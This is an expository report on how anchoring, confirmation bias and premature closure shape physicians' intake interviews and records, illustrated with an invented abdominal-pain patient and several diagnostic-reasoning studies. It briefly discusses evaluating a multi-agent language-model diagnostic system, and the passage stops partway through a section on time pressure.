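# Anchoring and missed evidence when one physician takes the history, and whether multi-agent AI can reduce them

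## How a first outpatient visit produces a diagnosis

An outpatient visit begins with intake, when a clinician hears why the patient has come, asks about the problem and its background, and writes down the answers. Usually one physician does this alone while working out a diagnosis, often in a few minutes. The physician's early suspicions affect which questions come next, and a fact that nobody asks about may never be recorded.

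Researchers have studied how physicians reach diagnoses since the 1970s. Much of their work concerns cognitive biases, which are predictable departures from sound reasoning. *Clarifying the muddle* (2026), a taxonomy of these biases, reports that more than a hundred have been identified in medicine. Anchoring, confirmation bias and premature closure bear most directly on intake. In the last few years, developers have proposed countering them with software in which several AI programs, each in the role of a different specialist, reason about the same patient. Judging that proposal requires knowing what happens in an ordinary visit, which is easiest to see by following a single patient.

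### From the complaint to the note

Take an invented patient, a woman of 62 who telephones a clinic about pain in her stomach. The receptionist types "heartburn?" beside her name.

Her abdominal pain could have many causes, and quite possibly no one will ever identify the cause. Price, Gibson and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnoses after newly recorded abdominal pain in primary care*, followed 125,793 patients in England aged 40 or over for a year after the pain first appeared in their records. Among women aged 60 to 69, 6.3% were later diagnosed with a urinary tract infection, 5.4% with an upper digestive problem such as reflux or an ulcer, 4.8% with diverticular disease (pouches in the wall of the bowel), 3.2% with gallstones and 2.4% with irritable bowel syndrome. About 74% received none of the 44 diagnoses on the researchers' list.

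The visit starts with the chief complaint, the patient's own short statement of why she is there. The clinical reference work StatPearls (2024) warns that the first complaint a patient mentions may not be the most important, and advises physicians to encourage patients to state all their problems before picking the main one.

The physician then takes the history, asking when the pain began, where it is, how long it lasts, what it feels like, what eases or worsens it, whether it spreads and how bad it gets. Questions about past illnesses, operations, medicines, family and habits follow. For abdominal pain alone, *A primary care approach to abdominal pain in adults* (Govender, Rangiah and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a list of some twenty key questions, on subjects ranging from aspirin and alcohol to recent travel and changes in the urine. A physician with ten minutes can rarely ask them all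 and has to choose. Suppose that this woman's pain comes in attacks of an hour or more, sits high in the abdomen towards the right, and sometimes reaches her right shoulder blade. Antacids don't help, and her urine has twice been as dark as tea. Together these facts suggest gallstones, perhaps with a stone blocking the flow of bile. But she has no reason to connect her urine with her stomach, and she won't mention it unless asked.

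The physical examination depends on what the history has led the physician to suspect. A physician who suspects the gallbladder will press under the patient's right ribs while she breathes in. If pain makes her catch her breath, this is called Murphy's sign and suggests that the gallbladder is inflamed. A physician who suspects the muscles of the abdominal wall will ask her to lift her head and shoulders off the couch and see whether the tenderness gets worse. A physician thinking only of heartburn may do neither. The choice of tests also depends on what the physician suspects after taking the history. For example, Govender and colleagues recommend an urgent ultrasound scan when a physician suspects gallstones in a patient with pain in the upper right abdomen.

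From this information the physician builds a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions still under consideration that could explain the findings. The US National Academies report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes the process as a loop in which the clinician gathers information, interprets it, arrives at a working diagnosis, and repeats these steps if the explanation doesn't fit. As the list shrinks to one or two candidates, the clinician checks whether the leading one accounts for all the symptoms and signs. Treatment can start before the diagnosis is certain, and the patient's response can provide further evidence. If this woman takes acid-suppressing tablets for a month and the attacks continue, reflux becomes less likely, but she has gone another month without effective treatment.

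The lasting record of the visit is the note, which many clinicians write in the SOAP format. StatPearls credits the format to the physician Larry Weed. The Subjective part contains what the patient reports, such as "stomach pain". The Objective part contains test results and what the clinician observes or measures, such as tenderness when the abdomen is pressed. The Assessment gives the differential diagnosis, from most to least likely, and the reasoning behind it. It includes less likely conditions that could do serious harm. The Plan lists tests, treatment and referrals.

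The format puts evidence before conclusions, but a physician who has already reached a conclusion can still fill in the evidence to match. StatPearls advises clarity over excessive detail, so the physician must choose what to include. If the note doesn't mention dark urine, the next physician to read it usually can't tell whether the patient said no or nobody asked. In this report, "evidence capture" means getting diagnostically relevant facts from the patient into the record. It fails when the physician does not ask for a fact, does not take it in, or does not write it down.

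### Early hypotheses and the questions they select

Physicians mostly start considering diagnoses while they are still collecting facts, although a SOAP note gives the impression that the thinking comes afterwards. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) describes how, in the early 1970s, groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched experienced clinicians and students interview standardized patients, who are actors trained to present a scripted case. The Michigan State participants thought aloud during the interview, while those at McMaster watched a videotape of it afterwards and explained what they had been thinking. Both groups of researchers found that the clinicians had several possible diagnoses within a few minutes and gathered the rest of their information to rule these in or out.

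*Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978) is the classic statement of this hypothetico-deductive account of diagnosis. Each hypothesis predicts further findings, and the physician asks about them. If the woman has gallstones, the pain should come in attacks; if she has reflux, it should probably burn and get worse when she lies flat.

The early studies did not establish whether ordinary physicians did this too. In *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice*, Barrows, Norman and colleagues (1982) picked 18 family physicians and 19 general internists at random and studied 62 encounters with simulated patients in a natural practice setting. These physicians also formed several hypotheses early and used them to guide the inquiry, rather than asking a routine set of questions and deciding at the end.

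This is usually a sensible way to work. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) examined 119 primary care encounters and found that physicians formed a correct hypothesis from the chief complaint alone in 78% of them. The history supplied it in another 16%. Physical examination and quick laboratory tests did more to eliminate alternatives than to suggest the right answer. Physicians who thought of the correct diagnosis had not necessarily settled on it, but the 78% figure explains why they trust their first thoughts.

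There is also a mathematical reason to let hypotheses choose the questions. The value of an answer depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the finding is if the patient has the disease than if she does not. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds of the disease by this ratio:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

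The 3.2% that Price and colleagues found for gallstones is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 30. In a made-up example, attacks of pain reaching the shoulder blade are five times as probable with gallstones as without, and dark urine is four times as probable. If a patient reports the pain, the probability of gallstones rises from 3% to about 14%. If the patient also reports dark urine, it rises to about 40%, provided that the two findings are independent both among patients with gallstones and among those without. A question that both groups answer in the same way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability. A physician needs to have thought of gallstones to know that the question about urine is more useful than questions of that kind.

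A thorough physician is not necessarily an accurate one, and Norman reports that thoroughness is a poor measure of expertise. The hypothetico-deductive method doesn't explain expertise either, because the students in those early studies also used it. The experts had better hypotheses than the students, though not more of them or sooner, and the accuracy of the early hypotheses strongly predicted the final conclusion. Some of that correlation may reflect that physicians who know more do better at every stage. Success on one case was also a weak predictor of success on the next. Correlations between cases were typically only 0.1 to 0.3, which suggests that knowledge of the particular disease matters more than general reasoning skill.

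Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, narrowed Elstein's own earlier theory. They concluded that experienced physicians probably test hypotheses explicitly only in difficult cases. In familiar ones they recognise a pattern, much as one recognises a face. The revision matters less for intake, because the first idea comes early whether it arises from deliberate thought or from recognition, and the physician still has most of the questions left to ask.

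Physicians can lower the risk by delaying specific questions a little. *Clinical Methods* (1990), a textbook edited by Walker, Hall and Hurst, distinguishes between characterising a symptom with open questions (what is it like, when does it happen, what sets it off?) and testing a hypothesis with yes-or-no questions. Going straight to yes-or-no questions may solve the problem quickly, but if it doesn't, according to the textbook, the physician has learned little and is likely to stop too soon.

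### Where the three biases enter the visit

Anchoring means giving an early piece of information or a first impression too much weight and adjusting too little to what comes later. It can begin before the patient speaks. Here the physician sees "heartburn?" on the appointment list and starts out fairly sure of reflux. The woman then describes hour-long attacks of pain that reach her shoulder blade and that antacids don't relieve. The physician becomes slightly less sure of reflux, but should have become much less sure. By the calculation above, the attacks alone should have raised the probability of gallstones from 3% to about 14%, and the physician has raised it to perhaps 5%.

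Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for the diagnosis already in mind. It mainly affects how the physician takes the history and chooses tests, and then how they interpret the results. The physician asks the same woman whether the pain burns, whether coffee makes it worse and whether she has had heartburn before. She says yes to two of the three, as many people would. The physician never asks about her urine. When she mentions that the pain sometimes follows a heavy meal, which fits gallstones as well as reflux, the physician counts it as evidence for reflux.

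Premature closure occurs when a physician accepts a diagnosis and stops searching before checking reasonable alternatives. *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond* summarizes it with the maxim "When the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops." Here, the physician writes "reflux" under Assessment and prescribes tablets without examining the gallbladder or ordering a scan.

Anchoring and confirmation bias are harder to tell apart than these examples suggest. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, point out that a pure anchor need not mean anything; in psychology experiments, an arbitrary number will do. A suggested diagnosis also puts a specific disease into the physician's head, and the physician may then look for support for it. "Heartburn?" could work in both ways at once. We can't tell which happened just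 from knowing that the physician ended up with reflux. We would also need to know what the physician suspected before seeing the word and which questions followed.

Researchers also dispute whether premature closure is a bias in its own right. Al Essa and colleagues, in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (2026), argue that it is instead a consequence of the confidence physicians place in an early, biased hypothesis. If so, telling physicians to keep looking doesn't address the cause. The argument seems right in the example, where the search ended early because reflux already looked settled. But a physician can also omit the same examination because the next patient is waiting.

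None of this shows how often physicians make these errors. Elstein and Schwarz wrote in 2002 that nobody had established how common the errors were, and they thought expert reasoning was very likely to be right in most cases.

### Teams of specialists and teams of agents

Doctors already address the limits of one person's view by discussing cases in multidisciplinary teams, which bring together specialists from several fields. Suppose the woman eventually has her scan and it shows a mass near the bile duct where everyone expected a stone. A radiologist can explain what the images show, a pathologist what a tissue sample shows, a surgeon whether an operation is feasible, and an oncologist what drugs could achieve. Each may notice something the others would miss, and a specialist who finds a diagnosis obvious still has to convince the others.

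Hospitals don't convene such a meeting for every patient with a stomach ache. It takes several highly paid staff away from other patients, it has to be scheduled, and in a group like the one Price and colleagues followed, most cases would give the team nothing to decide. Hospitals therefore keep these teams for complex cases, where mistakes are more likely and more serious. As a result, the team usually gets involved late and works largely from a file that someone else began. Its members can reinterpret what is in the file, but if nobody asked the patient a question, they all lack the answer until one of them goes back to ask.

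In *Beyond the Individual*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a software version of the team that would be available at the first visit. Their system, Aegle, is a multi-agent system, meaning that it runs several language-model agents and combines their outputs. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in response to its input. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and a task within a larger system. It might be told, "You are a gastroenterologist; read this history and propose the next question." In Aegle, one agent selects which specialists to involve, the specialists examine the case separately, and another agent merges their proposals into a single question for the patient and, in the end, a single SOAP note.

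A human surgeon and a human radiologist have spent years training in different things, but the agents in a multi-agent system are often copies of one model, so the "surgeon" and the "radiologist" differ only in their instructions. Chen and colleagues start from the premise that teams of human specialists reduce anchoring and oversights. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that copies of a model will do the same.

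Researchers therefore need to test separately whether the system diagnoses well, whether it anchors less, and whether it makes the physician anchor less. They can measure diagnostic accuracy by giving the system cases with known diagnoses and counting how many it gets right. A high score doesn't show that it anchors less, because a system may do well on ordinary cases and still anchor on a misleading first clue. To test for anchoring, researchers have to plant such a clue, or change the order of the facts, and see whether the diagnosis changes. To measure the effect on the physician, they have to include the physician in the experiment. A physician who opens the visit by reading an AI-written summary has a new first impression, and if the summary suggests reflux, it may anchor the physician in the same way as the receptionist's "heartburn?"

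## How an early impression narrows the search for a diagnosis

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in a 1974 article, *Judgment under Uncertainty*. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked volunteers whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the value they are given, adjust it, and stop adjusting too soon.

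A receptionist's note of "heartburn?" carries some information, unlike a number on a wheel, because she probably typed what the patient told her. It also names a disease, which gives the physician something to ask about. An early impression like this can therefore lead to a wrong diagnosis in two ways. The physician may give later findings too little weight, or may never ask the question that would have revealed the most important one.

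### Two errors with the same result

These errors are hard for an outside observer to tell apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose that before the physician asks any questions, the odds that a patient has a disease are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. The patient has two findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, which are independent of each other both in patients with the disease and in patients without it.

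| What the physician does | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about both findings and gives each its full weight | 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1 | 50% |
| Asks about both and gives each half its weight | 1/9 × √3 × √3 = 1/3 | 25% |
| Asks about only one and gives it its full weight | 1/9 × 3 = 1/3 | 25% |
| Asks about only one and gives it half its weight | 1/9 × √3 ≈ 0.19 | 16% |

Halving a finding's weight means taking the square root of its likelihood ratio, because likelihood ratios multiply. Two findings at half weight should together count as much as one at full weight, so a ratio of 3 becomes √3 for each, since √3 × √3 = 3.

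A physician who underweights both findings and a physician who asks about only one arrive at the same 25%. The physician who underweighted them can still record both in the note, and a colleague who reads them there can reweigh them and reach 50%. But if the physician never asked about one of the findings, reconsidering the case won't supply it, so someone has to go back and ask the patient.

Rereading the note can even make the estimate less accurate if the reader assumes that an unmentioned finding is absent. Suppose the absence of the second finding has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The reader will then calculate the odds as 1/9 × 3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which puts the probability back at 10%, although the patient has both findings.

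Physicians seldom do this arithmetic, but they can still give too little weight to what they find. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* gives the example of a patient whom physicians send home from the low-acuity part of an emergency department but would have admitted if they had seen the same patient in the high-acuity part.

### A triage note about heart failure

The largest body of data on anchoring in real practice also comes from emergency departments. A patient with heart failure who arrives short of breath may have worsening heart failure, but may also have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung that can kill and needs different treatment. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 such visits to 104 US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and clinics between 2011 and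 2018.

Ly and colleagues studied visits by patients with diagnosed heart failure. Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse typed a short reason for the visit. This entry mentioned heart failure in only 4.1% of visits, when it might read "SOB/CHF", for shortness of breath and congestive heart failure. Most entries gave only the shortness of breath. The researchers compared what happened next in visits with and without the mention, adjusting for recorded differences between the patients.

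| Outcome after adjustment | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Physician tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average wait for that test, among patients who had one | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Physician ordered BNP, a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

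The argument for anchoring depends on the last row, which shows that about the same share of patients had a clot diagnosed within 30 days whether or not heart failure was mentioned. If a mention of heart failure were a sign that embolism was less likely, physicians would have been right to test less, and the rate would have been lower among patients with the mention. Ly and colleagues infer that the physicians anchored on heart failure and that the clots were found later.

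That inference could be wrong because the two groups of patients differed from the start. Those whose notes mentioned heart failure had had it for longer and had been hospitalized for it more often. They were also less likely to have had a previous clot, a recent cancer diagnosis or a fast heartbeat, all of which make embolism more likely, so a physician could reasonably have tested them less. Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences, compared visits to the same physician, and found much the same result in a smaller sample of matched patients. They couldn't adjust for facts missing from the data, such as whether the patient was coughing up blood, or whether the nurse knew that the patient came in with heart failure every few months.

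The 30-day rate is also an imperfect measure of how many patients had a clot on arrival. Some may have developed one afterwards, and if patients with more severe heart failure did so more often, equal rates at 30 days could hide a lower rate on arrival. In that case the physicians were partly right. But physicians who test less may never find some of the clots, which would make the true rate in this group higher than 1.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, so the data are compatible with about a fifth fewer embolisms in this group or about a third more.

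Ly and colleagues think anchoring probably contributes little to late diagnosis compared with other factors. Even when the note didn't mention heart failure, physicians diagnosed only about a fifth of the eventual embolisms during the visit.

They also can't rule out that the patient, rather than the note, influenced the physician. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the physician too, and in that case rewording the note would change nothing. Fewer tests for embolism and more for heart failure suggest a selective search, one of the two errors in the invented example, but hospital records don't show what the physicians asked or thought.

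The setting limits how far the result applies to a first outpatient visit. These patients were 72 on average, almost all were men, and their physicians could order a scan within about an hour. A clinic physician who overlooks a possibility may not see the patient again for weeks, so the same mistake could delay the diagnosis longer. That is a guess, though. Ly and colleagues also studied only one pair of diseases in one health system.

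### Selective questions and distorted answers

To study what physicians ask and how they interpret the answers, researchers need to control the patient's answers. Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009), in *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, presented 84 family physicians with a computer-based case. The patient is a 60-year-old ex-smoker with a week of chest pain, which he first felt while lifting a washing machine. He thinks he has pulled a muscle. The physicians could ask for any further information, and a researcher displayed it.

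A physician who asked the right questions would learn that the pain came on when the man worked in his garden, went away when he rested and was getting worse. It had spread to his right arm the day before, and his father had had a heart attack at 65. All of this suggested a heart problem. The muscles between his ribs were tender, so a pulled muscle was also possible, but a physician could not safely rule out heart disease, and the man needed further investigation.

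Forty-seven of the physicians diagnosed only a muscular problem, and 45 of those sent him home with painkillers. These 45 asked for an average of 16 items of information, compared with 20 for the other physicians, and finished in 6.5 minutes rather than 9. Of the 45, 37% requested an electrocardiogram, compared with 82% of the others, and 38% found out that rest relieved the pain, compared with 74%. They were more likely to press on the chest, the examination most likely to support a diagnosis of a pulled muscle.

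However, many of them asked the right questions and then explained the answers away. Kostopoulou and colleagues replayed the case to 52 of the physicians and asked what each answer had meant to them. Among those who had asked what brought the pain on, 14 of the 19 who suspected heart disease took the gardening as a sign of it, compared with 2 of the 22 who had settled on a muscle injury. All of them knew that pain on exertion suggests a heart problem. Those who favoured a muscle injury tended to decide that gardening wasn't really exertion, or that it aggravated the injury. One thought a torn muscle could "get worse before it gets better". Another, who suspected heart disease, said that a pulled muscle "would tend to get better or stay static".

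The physicians gave these explanations after making the diagnosis, so some may have been justifying it rather than remembering how they reached it. Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians’ Diagnostic Judgments*, avoided this problem by collecting judgements as the facts arrived. They gave 102 physicians three written cases, each with two competing diagnoses, such as heart failure and chronic lung disease for a breathless patient. The opening facts favoured one of the two, and the next few favoured neither. Physicians rated which diagnosis each new fact supported, and by how much. A control group of 36 physicians rated the same facts in random order, separately from the cases, so they had no earlier preference for a diagnosis to influence their ratings.

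The distortion is the difference between the two sets of ratings. Physicians with a leading diagnosis shifted their ratings of the neutral facts in its favour, by an average of 1.04 points on a 21-point scale if they had more than ten years in practice and 1.78 if they had fewer. Small shifts like these can accumulate. Suppose a physician treats each of four neutral facts as if it had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of the leading diagnosis. The physician's estimated odds of that diagnosis roughly double (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.1) without any new evidence for it. Distortion was also greater when belief in the leading diagnosis was stronger, so a physician who becomes more confident may distort the next fact more.

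In the last case, the researchers added facts that contradicted the opening ones. Of the physicians who had begun by leaning the way the opening facts pointed, 56% remained committed to that diagnosis. This doesn't by itself show poor judgment, because the contradicting facts were the same ones that opened the case for physicians steered the other way. By the end, the evidence was roughly balanced and either leaning was defensible. Physicians who distorted more were also more likely to stay with their first diagnosis, which is better evidence that distortion matters.

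The size of the effect in a consulting room is harder to estimate. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, asked 50 family physicians to think aloud while they rated facts of this kind. Half used a single scale running from one diagnosis to the other. The rest rated each diagnosis on a separate scale, and they said much more often that a fact did not support the diagnosis they thought less likely (26% of their evaluations, against 7% with the single scale). The type of scale therefore changed the reasoning it was supposed to measure. Nurek and Kostopoulou also point out that physicians in practice may not weigh each fact against competing diagnoses at all.

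Another experiment by the same group gives a rough idea of how much of the damage from an early impression comes from questions the physician doesn't ask. In *The Role of Physicians’ First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers*, Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues presented 90 British family physicians with three patients over 60 who might have cancer. One had constipation, one had a cough and one had back pain. Each symptom also had a more ordinary possible explanation, such as irritable bowel syndrome for the constipation, and no patient had an alarm symptom such as rectal bleeding. The researchers recorded what the physicians said after they read a short introduction but before they asked any questions.

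When physicians mentioned cancer in their first impression, they included it among their diagnoses in 62% of consultations, compared with 25% when they didn't. Physicians who had thought of cancer also asked more questions relevant to it, such as whether the patient had lost weight or appetite. The number of these questions statistically accounted for 29% of the link between first impression and final diagnosis. Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that a sizeable part of the rest came from how physicians interpreted the answers.

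The researchers didn't measure interpretation in this experiment, though, so the remaining 71% is not an estimate of its effect. Some physicians may have kept cancer on their list throughout, whatever they heard. Counting questions is also crude, because one decisive question can be worth more than five weak ones, so the true share due to unasked questions could be higher than 29%. The researchers also didn't assign the first impressions at random. Physicians who thought of cancer early may have known more about how it presents, and would then have done better anyway.

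Some patients returned for a second consultation a few weeks later, no better and with new symptoms. Physicians referred 57% of them appropriately, up from 33% at the first consultation, but the proportion they diagnosed with cancer rose only from 49% to 53%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians, because patients they had already referred, often those in whom they had suspected cancer, didn't come back. Still, a physician can evidently decide that a persistent cough needs a scan without changing their mind about its cause, and that may be enough for the patient.

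### Diagnoses that patients suggest

Patients increasingly arrive with a diagnosis of their own, often from the internet. In a 2025 experiment with written cases, Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues found that a patient's suggestion of a serious disease significantly influenced physicians' diagnostic decisions (regression coefficient 1.396, p = 0.016). They interpreted this as anchoring.

Martínez and Martínez accept the result but not the interpretation. As with "heartburn?", the suggestion may have anchored the physicians, started a one-sided search, or done both. The experiment can't show which, because the researchers didn't ask physicians what they suspected before hearing the suggestion.

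They propose an experiment with four groups. Some physicians would hear the patient's suggestion, and others would hear something meaningless, such as "you are the 47th patient today". Half of each would write down their hypotheses before hearing the remark, and half after. If the meaningless remark shifted judgements, that would be anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. They would also record which questions the physicians asked and which tests they requested. If physicians mostly requested tests that could support the patient's idea, and neglected those that could rule out alternatives, the problem would be confirmation bias.

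The objection to the original experiment is sound, but a meaningless remark may be a poor test. The number 47 might shift an estimate of probability, but it doesn't favour any particular disease, so it could easily have no effect on a diagnosis even if physicians anchor heavily on information that does. First impressions in a clinic nearly always mean something. Recording the questions physicians ask seems more useful, since it would show whether they failed to collect the evidence or collected it and discounted it.

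A patient's suggested diagnosis can also be good evidence, since the patient may have had the disease before or have a brother with it. Physicians should give such a suggestion some weight, so an experiment shows bias only if it shows that they gave it too much. They may sometimes give it very little. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 25 physicians watched videotaped consultations with complications such as a patient's poor English, emotional volatility or an incorrect suggested diagnosis. The incorrect suggestion was among the complications that the physicians most often reported dismissing, but an idea can still affect people who believe they have dismissed it.

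### Bias or missing knowledge

Researchers who agree that a misleading start can produce errors still disagree about the cause. The physicians Pat Croskerry and Mark Graber emphasise bias. In their view, quick intuitive judgement goes wrong in predictable ways, so a physician may miss a diagnosis despite knowing enough to make it. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 cases of diagnostic error and identified cognitive factors in 74. Premature closure was the most common of these factors, and lack of knowledge was rare.

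*Assessment of Diagnostic Skills in Specialist Examinations Should Include Lessons Learnt From Misdiagnosis* supports this view. It describes an examination in which nine trainee doctors saw patients and were given the kind of misleading background information that had accompanied real misdiagnoses. They identified the key findings in only 8 of 35 encounters. When the examiners then asked a direct question without the misleading information, the trainees got the findings right in 22 of the 27 encounters where they had missed them, so most had the knowledge but hadn't used it.

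In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2017), Geoffrey Norman and his colleagues put more weight on gaps in physicians' knowledge. They argue that slow, analytical thinking also produces errors and that teaching physicians to recognise biases does little good. On this view, the trainees' examination is weaker evidence than it seems, because a direct question tells the trainee where to look, and knowing where to look is a large part of expertise. Norman's earlier finding that success on one case hardly predicts success on the next also fits this view, because if some physicians were more prone to bias, they should do badly on case after case.

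Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, tested the two explanations against each other. They gave trainee physicians cases with and without a salient distracting feature, a detail that strongly suggests the wrong disease. They also compared trainees who knew more about the features that distinguish the competing diseases with trainees who knew less. Trainees took longer and felt less confident when a distracting feature was present, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. The more and less knowledgeable trainees did not differ in time or confidence on these cases. Knowledge of the distinguishing features was the main predictor of whether trainees resisted the distraction.

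This is hard to reconcile with *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, a study involving several of the same researchers. They gave 58 medical students similar cases, reasoning that students who stopped searching early would spend less time on a misleading case, while students torn between hypotheses would spend more. They concluded that premature closure was responsible for the bias. Perhaps students stop early where more experienced physicians hesitate, but nobody has compared the two groups directly.

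Defenders of the bias account can reply that the distracting feature itself caused errors in these experiments, since the researchers added it to some versions of a case and left it out of others. Knowledge may protect physicians against a bias, in which case both would help explain the errors. Training in general does not seem to protect them enough. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues, in *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, found that 124 medical providers and trainees anchored on a previous assessment, and that the effect did not vary significantly between medical students and practising physicians. Norman's side can answer that years of training are a poor measure of whether someone knows how to tell two particular diseases apart.

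The case of the man with chest pain suggests that both sides are right about different facts. Forty physicians asked whether his pain spread, and only seven correctly took its spread to the right arm as a sign of heart disease. Of the 24 who asked and had settled on a muscle problem, 16 took it as evidence against heart disease, apparently because textbooks describe pain in the left arm. They lacked knowledge, as did most of the physicians who suspected heart disease. In the case of the gardening, the physicians knew the rule but found a reason not to apply it. In the invented example, a physician who hears about both findings but doesn't know that one of them matters will give it a ratio of 1 and also end at 25%. Teaching would correct that error, but a reminder to keep an open mind probably wouldn't.

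Looking back at real errors is a poor way to decide between the explanations. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight accounts of a diagnosis and mark which biases they saw. The researchers varied the ending so that the same reasoning led to a correct diagnosis in some versions and a wrong one in others. The physicians found an average of 3.45 biases when the diagnosis was wrong and 1.75 when it was right. They agreed hardly better than chance on which biases were present, even though, as Martínez and Martínez note, they were experts in diagnostic error.

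This weakens the evidence from Graber's 100 cases, because the reviewers knew from the start that each had ended in an error. It doesn't affect experiments in which researchers plant a misleading clue and compare the diagnoses physicians make with and without it, since those don't require anyone to recognise a bias. But these experiments can't show how often physicians anchor in ordinary practice, because the researchers choose how many misleading cases to include.

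Published estimates of how often physicians anchor vary too widely to be of much use. Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on bias among physicians in *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, and *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making* notes that the reported rate of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8% across the three most comprehensive studies. Physicians can hardly differ that much from one study to the next, so most of the range probably reflects which cases the researchers chose and what they counted as anchoring.

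## What short visits leave out of the history and the record

The woman with stomach pain has twice noticed that her urine was dark. For the next physician to find this in her record, her first physician has to ask about it, take in the answer and write it down. A physician who has fixed on an early idea can fail at any of these steps, and so can an open-minded physician who is short of time.

### Minutes for each problem

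*Global health worker visit time variation* (Murphy, Raza and colleagues, 2026) combined 166 studies of visit length. Visits to general practitioners (GPs, or family physicians) averaged 13.4 minutes. Across all kinds of health worker, first visits averaged 23.8 minutes and follow-up visits 15.1. The average was 21.5 minutes in high-income countries and 8.6 in low-income countries, though only four studies came from low-income countries. Results varied so much between studies that none of these averages describes a typical visit. The paper also cites an earlier review, which estimated that about half the world's population gets five minutes or less with a primary care physician.

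American visits are longer, but physicians often have several problems to cover. *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing* (Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2023) used time stamps from the electronic records of 8.1 million primary care visits in 2017. The median physician averaged 18.9 minutes per patient, and new patients got about 4 minutes more than established ones. Visits with five or more recorded diagnoses lasted only 9.1 minutes longer than visits with one, or little more than two minutes for each additional diagnosis.

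Longer visits were not much better on Neprash and colleagues' quality measures. Physicians prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic in 55.7% of visits for colds and similar infections, and each extra minute was associated with a rate 0.11 percentage points lower, or about one point for ten minutes. But a prescription is a poor guide to the quality of the history, and the records don't include what the physician did with the extra time.

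### The patient's opening statement

A patient's best chance to mention something the physician hasn't thought of comes at the start, before the specific questions begin. In *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues studied recordings of 112 visits in the United States. Clinicians asked what the patient wanted to discuss, or otherwise drew it out, in only 40 visits. In 27 of those, they interrupted the answer after a median of 11 seconds. Earlier studies of general medical visits found averages of 18, 23 and 16.5 seconds.

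Physicians usually interrupted with a closed question. If the woman starts to describe her attacks and the physician asks "Does it burn?", the rest of the conversation is about heartburn.

Patients who were not interrupted finished in a median of 6 seconds. Singh Ospina and colleagues suspect that many of them had simply said they had no concerns, whereas a patient with a long story gives the clinician more time to interrupt. Mohammed and Yeung (2019) objected in a letter that the study's figures undermine its conclusion, because if patients need 6 seconds and get 11 before an interruption, at least half should have finished. But the two figures describe different patients, and neither shows how long the interrupted patients would have gone on. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* gives an average of 30 seconds for the opening statement, and Singh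 Ospina and colleagues cite studies with an average of 92 seconds.

These recordings are weak evidence about first visits for a new complaint. They came from trials of decision aids for conditions such as diabetes and osteoporosis, so many of the clinicians already knew why the patient was there. The visits lasted a median of 30 minutes, so short appointments are unlikely to explain the interruptions. Interrupting a patient who is recounting a history the GP already knows can save time for more useful questions. Letting the woman finish would not have been enough by itself, because she saw no connection between her urine and her stomach.

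### Diagnosing against the clock

Experiments disagree about whether time pressure makes diagnoses less accurate. In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?*, ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) gave eight written cases to 42 residents (physicians in specialist training). After each case, 23 of the residents saw a message saying they were behind schedule, however fast they had worked. These residents spent 96 seconds on each case and scored 0.33 out of 1 for accuracy, while the others spent 152 seconds and scored 0.51.

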